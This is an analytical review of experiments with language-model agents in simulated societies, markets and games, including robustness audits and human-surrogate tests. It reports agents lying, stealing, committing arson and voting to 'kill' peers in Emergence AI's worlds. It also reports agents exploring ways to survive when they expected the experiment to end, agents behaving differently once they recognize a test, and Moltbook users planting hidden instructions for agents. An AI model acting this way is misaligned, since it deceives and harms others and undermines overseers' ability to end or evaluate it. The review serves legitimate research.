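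Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than imitation. An agent that had adopted its neighbours' norms would presumably also steal from agents that had done nothing to it, and Kade didn't. No one burned any Claude agent's home in the all-Claude world, so we don't know how those agents would have reacted. Emergence AI's platform can simulate a single rogue agent, so we could test this directly by adding an arsonist to an otherwise peaceful town of Claude agents. If they also robbed the arsonist, the mixed population would not be needed to explain what Kade did.

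The results on lying are also hard to fit to the theory. Neither of the two Claude agents in the mixed world told a verified lie, although the Gemini agents there told ten. The 18 lies in the Claude world came from a few episodes among ten agents, so two agents could easily have told none by chance. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that bad company made Claude less honest.

Akkil and colleagues emphasize that the mixed world's crime curve rose quickly and then levelled off, and they suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation, given in the company's post, is that seven of the ten agents had died. The dead included Mira, which had committed 102 of the 237 crimes and cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

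The crime counts need checking. The post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, not 237, and the paper attributes 28 arsons to Flora in one passage and 56 in another.

Agents can still influence one another. In many repeated runs of the naming game, they adapted to their partners. But they were choosing between meaningless letters, and Emergence World doesn't yet show that crime or honesty spreads the same way. A convincing test would keep an agent's model, role and instructions the same, change only its neighbours, and repeat the comparison in many towns.

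### The company's remedy

Emergence AI concludes that agents need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software outside the language model that provably blocks forbidden actions. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such a product, which is a reason to examine its argument carefully. Part of the argument is sound. If the designers had removed the arson tool, no agent could have burned anything, whatever model it used.

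The experiment doesn't test the remedy, though, because none of its worlds had a barrier against the crimes it counted. And such a barrier wouldn't have stopped the lies in the Claude world, which were ordinary messages asking for money. Software that blocked all such messages would also have blocked pleas from agents that really were about to die.

In September, the company released results from a second experiment. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days while researchers introduced phishing attacks and false information. Agents accepted false claims without checking them and voted to kill another agent. When they believed that people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive. Introducing shocks deliberately is better than waiting for them to happen, because researchers know when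 each one occurred. But Barkley gives no counts and mentions no world without shocks, and the first experiment already showed that agents can lie and steal without them.

### Minecraft and Moltbook

Earlier long simulations had more agents but ran for much less time. *Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, put between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. It reported that the agents took up specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on a religion. According to Akkil and colleagues, its simulations lasted four hours, or 12 days in the game.

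It is easy to read too much into such stories. As in the naming game, the agents may partly have been repeating what they learned in training, which included many descriptions of farmers, guards and priests. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) criticize researchers for offering a few believable transcripts as evidence of realism. They argue that the environment, the schedule and the information agents start with can dominate the outcome. They are writing about simulations of people, but their criticism applies equally to claims that AI agents are building civilizations.

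Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents, avoids one of these problems because nobody designed it as an experiment. Li and Tao cite reports that tens of thousands of agents had formed governments, currencies and a religion there. It is hard to tell how much of this the agents did themselves.

People shape what the agents post even when they don't write the posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set their agents' beliefs, personality, topics and posting rules. An agent that calls for a revolution may be following its owner's instructions. The study also found people bypassing the site's checks to run spam campaigns and to plant hidden instructions for other agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) adds that one person may control several agents, and that some posts may come from people pretending to be agents.

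*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate human from machine activity by the timing of posts. An agent running on its own tends to post at regular intervals, whereas a person who keeps stepping in makes the intervals irregular. After an outage forced agents to log in again, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were running those accounts but doesn't prove it, because an owner who watches an agent closely would get it back online quickly whether or not the owner wrote its posts.

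With that method, the study traced the site's most famous story, that its agents were becoming conscious, to accounts with clear signs of human involvement. The story still had effects outside the site, where a cryptocurrency rose by 1,800% on the premise that machines had become sentient.

The agents that did seem to run by themselves mostly posted without interacting with each other. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and mutual exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks. Activity was also very uneven. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. If most posts attract little attention, a count of agents or posts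 greatly overstates how much interaction takes place.

An agent can be influenced by a post it never answers. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action. This would matter a great deal if other agents obeyed, but the count doesn't show whether they did. The site's operators could find out by hiding a random selection of posts from some agents and comparing their later actions with those of the other agents.

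## How far do results depend on how the simulation was set up?

Emergence World told one agent to manufacture conflict and then counted fights, so the instruction could have affected the count. Most simulations contain less obvious choices that could also affect their results. A finding is robust if it survives reasonable changes to the prompt, model or design. Experiments that deliberately make such changes have found that some barely affect the result and others almost completely reverse it, and it is hard to predict which choices will matter.

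### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Within a round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

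The two agents ran on the same model and had the same persona, a strategic player that wants to maximize its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as a short paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times with each of four models. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The figures below show the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the list or table replaced the paragraph.

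| Model | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The drop for GPT-5.2 is far too large to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88 points. It is less clear what the agents were responding to, because the three texts don't mean exactly the same thing. In the paragraph, the player seeks an advantage "while staying competitive". The list makes this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", which an agent could reasonably take as a stronger push to compete.

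The table contains the same instruction, so it offers a partial check. If the instruction caused the drop in cooperation, both the list and the table should have reduced it, and with Gemini they reduced it equally. But GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the paragraph, so the instruction alone can't explain why it cooperated less with the list. The table does label the instruction "Style", which may have softened it.

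The study used only one text in each format, so we can't conclude that lists in general make GPT-5.2 less cooperative. A better test would use ten paragraphs and ten lists, by writers who didn't know the purpose of the study. It would also help to count unreadable replies. The program tried once more after an unreadable reply and then recorded a defection, so a format that caused more unreadable replies would appear to make the agents less cooperative.

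Other changes had smaller effects. Changing how the agents' history was laid out moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. Describing the choices as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player raised it by 19.3 points over a standard description of the game. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so agents given the standard description cooperated at most 80.7% of the time. But the same paragraph persona had produced 98.2% cooperation in the persona experiment, where the prompt described the same game in slightly different words.

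### When agents face each other

Ye and colleagues call their result a butterfly effect because a small change to each agent may grow as the agents react to one another. To measure this, they also had each agent play four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The measure of amplification is

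A = S(two agents) − S(programs)

Replacing the paragraph with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 0.752 when two agents played each other and by an average of 0.271 when an agent played the four programs, a difference of 0.481. The difference was 0.462 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.287 for Gemini. DeepSeek's cooperation rate changed more against the programs (0.101) than between two agents (0.013). These figures measure the size of each change, whether cooperation rose or fell.

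Amplification can arise even when a persona changes only an agent's first move. Suppose an agent always copies its opponent's last move, and a new persona lowers its chance of cooperating in the first round from 100% to 50%. Against programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random, only the first round changes, so the agent's cooperation over ten rounds falls by 5 points. Against tit-for-tat, if the agent defects first, the two players take turns defecting for the rest of the game, and the agent's cooperation falls by 25 points on average. The average fall across the four programs is 10 points. When two such agents play each other, they defect in every round if both start by defecting, and average cooperation falls by 50 points. A is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

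The GPT-5.2 agents may not have worked this way, because their prompts also changed between the two settings. Agents playing against a program were told that their opponent followed an unknown fixed policy, while agents playing against another agent were told that it was a model with the same prompt framing. An agent that believes it is playing against a copy of itself has a reason to cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice.

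The table persona suggests that results depend on whether an agent plays a fixed opponent or another agent. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper on the same experiments, reports that when the opponent always cooperated, GPT-5.2 agents given the persona as a table earned 2.00 points more per round than those given it as a paragraph. That is the largest gap possible, so the table agents must have defected practically every time and the paragraph agents practically never. But when two agents played each other, cooperation was about 97% or more with both formats. Someone who tested only single agents would have concluded that the table made agents far less cooperative.

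Comparing first-round choices between the settings could distinguish the two explanations. In that round the agents have not yet seen each other's behaviour, so any difference must come from the prompt or from chance. The researchers logged every round, so the comparison needs no new runs.

Ye and colleagues made 48 such comparisons across all the changes to persona, game description and memory. Interaction amplified the effect in only nine, reduced it in 15 and made no detectable difference in the other 24. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so a few of these results are probably due to chance. A test on single agents can evidently miss a large effect in a group, but it can also raise a false alarm.

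### Who replies to whom

The second experiment in the butterfly paper simulated a social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed position on AI regulation. In each of 15 rounds, agents saw recent posts from their neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues measured whether agents reposted and replied mainly to others who shared their position, using a score that is 0 if they mix as chance would predict and 1 if they interact only with their own side.

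In one test, researchers wrote the agents' personas either as bullet points or as prose. GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions, but chose the same target in only 55.1%. The second figure understates the agents' consistency, because the researchers counted a decision as a mismatch when neither version of the agent had a target. Agents also choose with some randomness, so two runs with identical personas would differ too.

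The group-level result is firmer. Writing the personas as prose lowered the final score by 0.194. That is about as large as the effect of changing how strongly the network connected like-minded agents, which in the position paper raised the score by 0.145, from 0.142 in the least clustered network to 0.287 in the most clustered. With Gemini, prose lowered the score by only 0.035, and with Claude Haiku and DeepSeek the score did not clearly change. DeepSeek agents given prose contacted the other side less often, whereas GPT-5.2 agents contacted it more.

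### Markets that work with random traders

Sometimes the rules of the simulated world produce a result almost regardless of who takes part. The classic demonstration uses a double auction, the kind of market that most stock exchanges run. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. If a buyer values an item at $3 and the seller's cost is $1, the trade creates a gain of $2, whatever the price. The market's efficiency is its total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible.

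Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, with no strategy or learning. When the researchers added a budget rule that stopped programs from buying above their value or selling below their cost, efficiency rose to nearly 100%. The rule largely determines who trades. A buyer with a value of $3 can bid up to $3, while one with a value of $1 can't bid more than $1, so the item tends to go to the buyer who values it more.

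If those traders had been language models, the market's efficiency could easily have been mistaken for evidence of their skill. But the result with random traders doesn't show that every double auction will be efficient. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, traced the result to a rule that cancelled all outstanding offers after every trade, which Gode and Sunder had mentioned as a simplification. With 200 random traders, average efficiency was 0.910 with this rule and 0.497 without it, and the worst of the 500 runs with the rule was more efficient than the best run without it. Cancelling the offers gave traders another chance to make a random offer, while without the rule each trader had only one chance.

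According to *Time Matters* (2021), the original result holds only when supply and demand respond to price in similar ways. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) reports that random traders did worse than people on a measure of how profits were spread among traders. So the market's rules may explain the total gain but not how it is divided.

Language models can do worse than the random traders did. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran a double auction ten times with each of three models, using 11 buyers, 11 sellers and no budget rule. Average efficiency in a round ranged from 0.36 to 0.91. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, did best, and the larger GPT-5.4 did worst, completing two to four trades in a round when six would have been ideal.

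GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent and waited. At that pace, an agent needs 100 turns to close a one-dollar gap, but all 22 agents shared 300 turns per round. Longer rounds or a minimum step of ten cents might have made the same agents look much more competent. Random traders in this market would be a useful baseline, since its rules differ from both of LiCalzi and colleagues' versions. Struski and colleagues also conclude that if agents often fail to reach the competitive price in a market that suits people well, a high price is weaker evidence that sellers are colluding.

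Li and Tao generalize the point to simulated societies. They want researchers to specify separately who sees what, who may act when, and how actions change the world, instead of leaving these to prompts and default settings. For example, if a researcher studies a new tax by describing it in every agent's prompt, every agent learns of it at the same moment, whereas many real people would hear about it late or never. The researcher has then already made an assumption about how quickly people react.

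Li and Tao present no new experiments, but the social-network simulation supports their argument. Raising the chance that an agent was active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the clustering score with all four models, by 0.07 to 0.11. Li and Tao also respond to the worry that explicit rules would make language-model simulations as rigid as older ones. They argue that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and schedules, where they are harder to check.

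### Agents that recognize the experiment

Changing the set-up may not help if the agents can identify the experiment. Ye and colleagues' basic prompt names the Prisoner's Dilemma and gives the number of rounds, and training data contains a lot of advice about this game. Most of the models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned also identified the naming game as a coordination game from its rules.

Recognition doesn't predict what an agent will do. In the textbook analysis of a ten-round game, both players should always defect. Neither can be punished after the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GPT-5.2 agents with the paragraph persona nearly always cooperated anyway, and earned more than two players who always defected would have.

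Researchers could test whether recognising a game changes how agents behave by disguising the game and keeping the incentives the same. For example, two suppliers could decide each month whether to honour a delivery promise, with the same payoffs as the original game but none of its familiar words. If behaviour changes, the name or the story affects it. The moral description in Ye and colleagues' experiment is a poor test of recognition because it left out the game's name but added loaded words such as "exploit".

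Results may also change if agents recognize that they are in a test. They may behave better than they would at work, or take risks that they would avoid if the money were real. Agents can act on such beliefs. In Emergence AI's second experiment, they explored ways to survive when they thought people might end the experiment. Researchers could ask copies of the agents what they think is going on, then check whether agents that suspected a test behaved differently. Suspicious agents may differ in other ways too, so removing signs of a test from half the runs would better isolate the effect of suspicion.

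As in the naming game, knowledge from training data is mainly a problem when the simulated agents stand in for people. Agents recognizing that they are in a test is also a problem when they stand in for AI agents, because a deployed purchasing agent will usually have no reason to think that its orders are imaginary.

### Repeating a study

Even two papers by the same team can differ on which setting matters. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the clustering, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. The butterfly paper compared the same two feed sizes and the same two activity levels, but found a significant effect for activity and not for feed size. The estimated effect of the longer feed fell from 0.030 in the position paper to 0.001 in the butterfly paper. Chance could account for much of that difference, and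 the papers also used different statistical tests.

A study also becomes harder for other teams to repeat when a company withdraws a model that it offers only through its own service. Struski and colleagues used dated versions of GPT-5.4, so readers know exactly which versions they tested, but those versions may not stay available. Another of their models was a preview version. If another team tests a newer model and gets a different result, the cause could be either the change of model or an error in the original study.

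Researchers can reduce this problem by including at least one open model, as Keppo and colleagues did with their pricing agents, because anyone can keep a copy of it. Complete logs let others check the analysis, though not rerun the experiment. In simple games, researchers can even preserve the agents' behaviour. Flint and colleagues' table lists choice probabilities for every possible history, so anyone who has it could rerun their naming game after the models were no longer available. That wouldn't work for agents that write free text, because they can face an unlimited number of histories.

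### What an audit involves

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS, short for Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations. Five of its 13 headings concern how the researcher presents a fixed set-up to the model, including format, wording and the order of instructions. The other eight concern the set-up itself, including the model, the agents' memory, the network and the population size.

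An accompanying "audit card" has five steps. The researcher states the claim, then sorts the possible changes into those that represent a real social condition and those that should make no difference. Before looking at any results, they write down what they will vary and what would count as the claim holding up. They then report the effects and label the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. The claim "GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably" is labeled sensitive to implementation because a bulleted list was enough to overturn it.

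The sorting step requires judgement. Ye and colleagues treat the agents' activity level as something that should not affect an echo chamber, but how often people post is arguably a real social condition. If it is, the same result would limit the claim's scope without discrediting it. The verdict also depends on the criterion for a claim's survival. In the position paper, the claim that an echo chamber forms was limited in scope because most interactions stayed within a group only in the more clustered networks. In the butterfly paper, the same claim was inconclusive because the researchers had set no threshold for what counts as an echo chamber.

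Cost is the main practical objection, and Ye and colleagues give no figures. If a team made one change under each of the 13 headings and ran the original and the 13 variants 30 times with each of four models, it would need 1,680 runs. A two-agent game with 20 model calls of 500 tokens each costs about 2 cents at $2 per million tokens, so the whole audit would cost about $34. For a society of 1,000 agents at $600 a run, it would cost about $1 million.

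A cheaper design would be to choose all 13 settings at random in every run. In 120 runs, each setting would take its original value about 60 times and its alternative the rest, so every run would contribute to all 13 comparisons. The large society would then cost $72,000 per model. Results would vary more from run to run, so the audit could miss small effects, but it should detect an effect about as large as the 75-point drop.

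Ye and colleagues want the strictest audits for claims that might guide policy, fewer checks for claims about why something happens, and only modest ones for exploratory work. When money is short, they suggest varying whatever is most likely to produce the claimed result by accident, and trying several models before making claims about language-model agents in general. These audits can't show that simulated people resemble real ones, so that claim needs separate evidence.

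### Claims that survive without an audit

One genuine case is enough to show that something can happen. An agent in Shapira and colleagues' study forwarded an email containing a social security number, and that result stands even if a different prompt would have prevented it. Fish and colleagues likewise showed that agents can charge high prices without being told to collude, although the wording of the prompts strongly affected how high the prices were. Such a case refutes a developer's claim that a failure is impossible. It is most useful when somebody might actually deploy the set-up.

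Claims about how often a failure occurs, how large an effect is or which model behaves worst depend much more on the setup. GPT-5.2 was much less cooperative with the list persona, whereas no persona format changed DeepSeek's cooperation by more than eight points. A ranking of models based on one persona could therefore change with another.

Several independent studies can partly substitute for an audit if their designs differ enough. Three teams using different models and prompts have found pricing agents charging above the competitive level, so it is unlikely that one team's code produced the effect. The size of the effect remains uncertain because it varied with the model and the prompt.

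## Do language-model agents behave like the people they stand for?

Researchers can test a human surrogate, an agent that stands in for a person, by giving it a task that people have already done. In some of these tests, agents have come fairly close to people's average behaviour, and they can predict many of a person's survey answers. They have done worse at matching how much people differ, how people react to each other, and what people do when money is at stake.

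### A game that people had already played

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeated a Prisoner's Dilemma that more than 1,200 people had played in networks, with a language model in each person's place. In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. Cooperators earned 7 points from each neighbour who cooperated, and defectors earned 10. Neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. The researchers called the choices green and brown so that the model would be less likely to recognize the game.

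One network was a regular grid in which players had an average of four neighbours. The other was uneven, and players had between two and 16. Each network also had a version in which players' neighbours changed every round. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
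| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

On the fixed grid, the agents' average cooperation rate was about 8 percentage points below people's, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But individual rates varied about two and a half times as much among people as among agents. Most of the agents' variation may have been due to chance, since identical agents that each cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds would have cooperation rates with a standard deviation of 0.064.

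Agents in the fixed uneven network varied almost as much as people did. One possible reason is that they had different numbers of neighbours, so the same model was responding to different situations.

The agents also followed different rules from people. People's likelihood of cooperating rose roughly linearly as more of their neighbours had just cooperated. The agents' responses were often steeper. On the fixed grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had done so, the opposite of people. For agents on that grid that had just cooperated, the probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points.

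A simulated population can match the average behavior of the people it stands for even if its agents follow different rules. For example, everyone in one population might cooperate 30% of the time, whatever the others do. In a second population, each person might cooperate with probability 0.12 + 0.6x, where x is the share who cooperated in the previous round. This population also settles at 30%, because 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.3.

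If a subsidy made a fifth of each population always cooperate, cooperation would rise to 44% in the first population and 57% in the second, where people without the subsidy respond to those who have it. A researcher who had checked only average cooperation before the subsidy couldn't have known which forecast to trust.

Even the match in averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model that came closest to people. They tried nine open models on the fixed grid, found very different levels of cooperation, and continued with a version of Llama 4. If nine models had cooperation rates scattered at random between 0% and 100%, the chance that at least one would land within 8 percentage points of the human average would be 79%.

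The other three networks are a fairer test, because the researchers didn't use them to choose the model. The averages on those networks differed by 4 to 9 points, though the game and its payoffs were the same. Choosing the closest model should have made the agents look more human, so it can't explain why they varied too little. Qwen3, the second-closest model, also varied less than people.

Some of the original participants may have played at random, so the researchers also tried replacing 20% of the agents with random players. In the fixed networks, cooperation then rose and fell more as it had among the human participants, but the agents' rules still didn't match people's.

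### Knowing a result without reproducing it

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. A social condition, such as a new law, affects what people believe and want. Their beliefs and goals lead to actions, which combine into an outcome for the group. Agents can match people at one stage and differ from them at the next.

First, agents may not act on their beliefs the way people do. Suppose people cooperate if and only if they think it is worthwhile, and a law raises the share who think so from 25% to 75%. Cooperation then rises by 50 percentage points. Agents with the same beliefs might always cooperate because their training made them agreeable, so the law would not change their behavior.

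The second gap is between individual actions and the group outcome. Suppose two players each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the first player repeats its choice in the next round. If the second player can't see that choice, it repeats its own, and the two match half the time. If it can see the choice, a person copies it, which raises matching to 100%, while an agent picks the opposite, which lowers it to zero. Every player still picks each number half the time, so comparing how often people and agents pick each number would show no difference.

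Zheng and colleagues tested whether models can predict human behavior that their agents fail to reproduce. They built 30 simulations from classic studies of people, each changing one social factor, such as a penalty or the information that players receive. They asked eight models to predict which way the change would move the result, then had agents running on the same models act out the scenario.

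The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the right direction 92% of the time and the wrong one 7% of the time. When its agents acted out the scenarios, the result moved in the right direction in 66% of runs and the wrong direction in 21%. Subtracting the wrong share from the right share gives scores of 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. All eight models scored higher at predicting than at simulating, and their simulation scores ranged from 0.140 to 0.453.

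Some of that gap may exist because the models remember the classic studies, which would help them name the right result without understanding why it occurred. But memory can't fully explain the weaker simulations. When the researchers put GLM-5.3's own prediction into its agents' instructions, the simulation score rose only to 0.520, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The wrong results may also overstate how often agents responded in the opposite direction to people, because the scoring counted any difference, however tiny, as a response in one direction or the other. If agents ignored the change in some simulations, random variation would produce about as many right results as wrong ones in those simulations. In that case, a score of 0.453 would mean that agents responded as people do in about 45% of simulations and didn't respond in the rest.

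The evidence that errors build up from stage to stage is suggestive. Agents did worse when more steps lay between the change and the outcome, and their average score was only 0.011 in simulations about networks and communication. However, Zheng and colleagues coded the number of steps by hand, and simulations with more steps may differ in other ways. They also couldn't observe the original participants' beliefs, so they couldn't identify the stage at which the agents first went wrong. GLM-5.3 scored between 0.220 and 0.593 depending on the wording of the agents' shared role instruction, a range almost as wide as the gap between prediction and simulation.

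### Agents built from interviews

Language models stand in for people best when they are given much more information about each person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study by several of the Smallville researchers, tested this approach. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. A language model then answered new questions as each person, with the transcript of that person's interview in its prompt.

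The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later. People don't always give the same answer twice, so their own consistency is a sensible benchmark for the agents. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as people's own earlier answers did. A later version used Claude Opus 5.5 and added survey answers to the interviews. The table shows its results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

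| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The best agents predicted people's answers about 92% as accurately as people reproduced their own, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on that scale. Measured from that baseline, the best agents closed about two thirds of the gap to people's own consistency, which is still a real achievement because it required telling one person from another.

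The extra information also made the simulated population more varied. The typical spread of answers was 70% of the human figure with demographic facts alone and 87% with interviews and surveys. In five psychology experiments, the effects measured in agents were still too large, by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs falls with the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who planned an experiment using effects inflated by that factor would recruit about 42 people when 1,000 were needed.

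Interviews did not help predict people's choices in games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using each person's own earlier choices gave 0.21. The agents came closer than people did to the choices that would earn the most money. For a simulated economy, this failure is more worrying than a wrong answer about religion or confidence in government. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of their values may not capture how they act when incentives change.

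They propose adding records of what people actually do. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It tested whether small models could predict a real user's next reply to a post or news article. Examples of the user's past replies worked better than a written biography, but the predictions were still poor. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, a model trained on such replies wrote, "You should be grateful you have a job," while the real user sympathized.

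Part of that inaccuracy is unavoidable, since people wouldn't write the same reply twice. Schwager and colleagues had no two-week retest to measure how much. Their results also show that a more realistic style doesn't guarantee a more accurate meaning. In Luxembourgish, which the models were less proficient in, training on users' replies brought the length and wording closer to the real replies but moved the meaning further away.

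Three of the researchers behind the interview study have since founded a company that simulates human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards. Tests by other teams would therefore be especially useful.

### Solvable problems and missing checks

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can overcome the five main obstacles to simulating people: too little variety, bias in portraying particular groups, sycophancy (a tendency to please the user), humanlike answers that come from unhumanlike processes, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations.

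A simple game illustrates the first. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the opponent receives 20 more. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.

Anthis and colleagues cite the interviews and a test on 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans as reasons for optimism. They report that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. But Zheng and colleagues class this work as a test of isolated responses. It is good evidence that models can forecast how people react to a message or a question, but it provides little evidence about a population whose members keep reacting to one another.

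*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 simulations of interacting agents meant to represent people. In 12 of them, a main check was whether the agents seemed human to researchers, hired raters or another language model. Fourteen relied mainly on a loose comparison with well-known social patterns, and 12 on data from people. Some studies used more than one of these checks.

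Believable conversations and familiar patterns are weak evidence that a simulated society works like a real one. One simulation in the review reproduced people's tendency to follow earlier likes and dislikes on Reddit, but its agents followed them more strongly than people do, a difference that checking only for the pattern would not have revealed.

Larooij and Törnberg want evidence of "operational validity", meaning that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended purpose. In their view, even the most rigorous studies in the review fell short. They also argue that language models may worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling, partly because nobody can trace a model's choice through billions of parameters.

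The two papers disagree less about present uses than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations now only for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. The papers differ mainly on whether better models and methods will fix the remaining problems. The interview study supports optimism about survey answers, where richer information reduced several errors at once, but gives little support for it in games with money, where neither interviews nor a newer model solved the problem.

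### How much likeness each use needs

A forecast of a single total, such as how many people would contribute to a common fund, may only require agents to match people's average behavior. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues think such forecasts can be informative when conditions are close to those of the human experiment. A forecast of who gains and who loses also requires agents to differ from one another as people do. A simulation of a basic income could get average working hours right but miss a small group who stop working and another who use the money to retrain.

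To predict the effect of a new policy, the agents must also decide by the same rules as people, because the policy changes what people are reacting to. Researchers could test this by checking the agents against one human experiment, then using them to predict the results of a second experiment with different incentives before anyone looks at those results.

An agent that votes or answers for a particular person has to match that person. In a poll, mistakes about individuals can cancel out if they aren't all in the same direction, but someone whose agent casts the wrong vote is still misrepresented. In the interview study, even the best prompted agents gave the wrong answer to about a quarter of the survey questions.

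Agents don't need to behave like people when a study is about the agents themselves. Larooij and Törnberg left such studies out of their review, so its criticisms don't apply to an experiment on whether pricing agents overcharge. The set-up still has to fit the question. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that the neighbours were human and report that this substantially changed the agents' behaviour. Their results therefore don't show how the same agents would treat neighbours they knew to be AI.

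## Have simulations tested whether people lose influence?

No published simulation appears to test the whole gradual disempowerment argument with language-model agents, although a limited search of research preprints could have missed one. Two experiments come close to testing parts of it. One measured how AI assistants affect bystanders' control over their surroundings, and the other measured who shapes the common language of mixed groups of people and AI agents.

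### From an argument to three variables

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. People steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but a government that depends on workers' taxes also has its own reasons to educate them and keep them healthy.

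AI could weaken institutions' reasons to serve people by taking over people's roles in them. Firms and governments that kept people in those roles would lose out to competitors that replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

They also argue that people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Companies that replace their workers can spend the profits on lobbying. If the government then supports the people who lost their jobs, it protects their incomes but gains power over them.

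*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that technology progresses without interruption. A simulation can avoid that dispute by directly raising the share of AI participants and measuring the effects. It would need at least three measurements.

The simplest measure of influence is the human share of income, but people could stay rich and still lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. A better measure is responsiveness, which is how much outcomes change when people's preferences change. If people want parks to get 10 percentage points more of a budget and parks get 8 points more as a result, responsiveness is 0.8.

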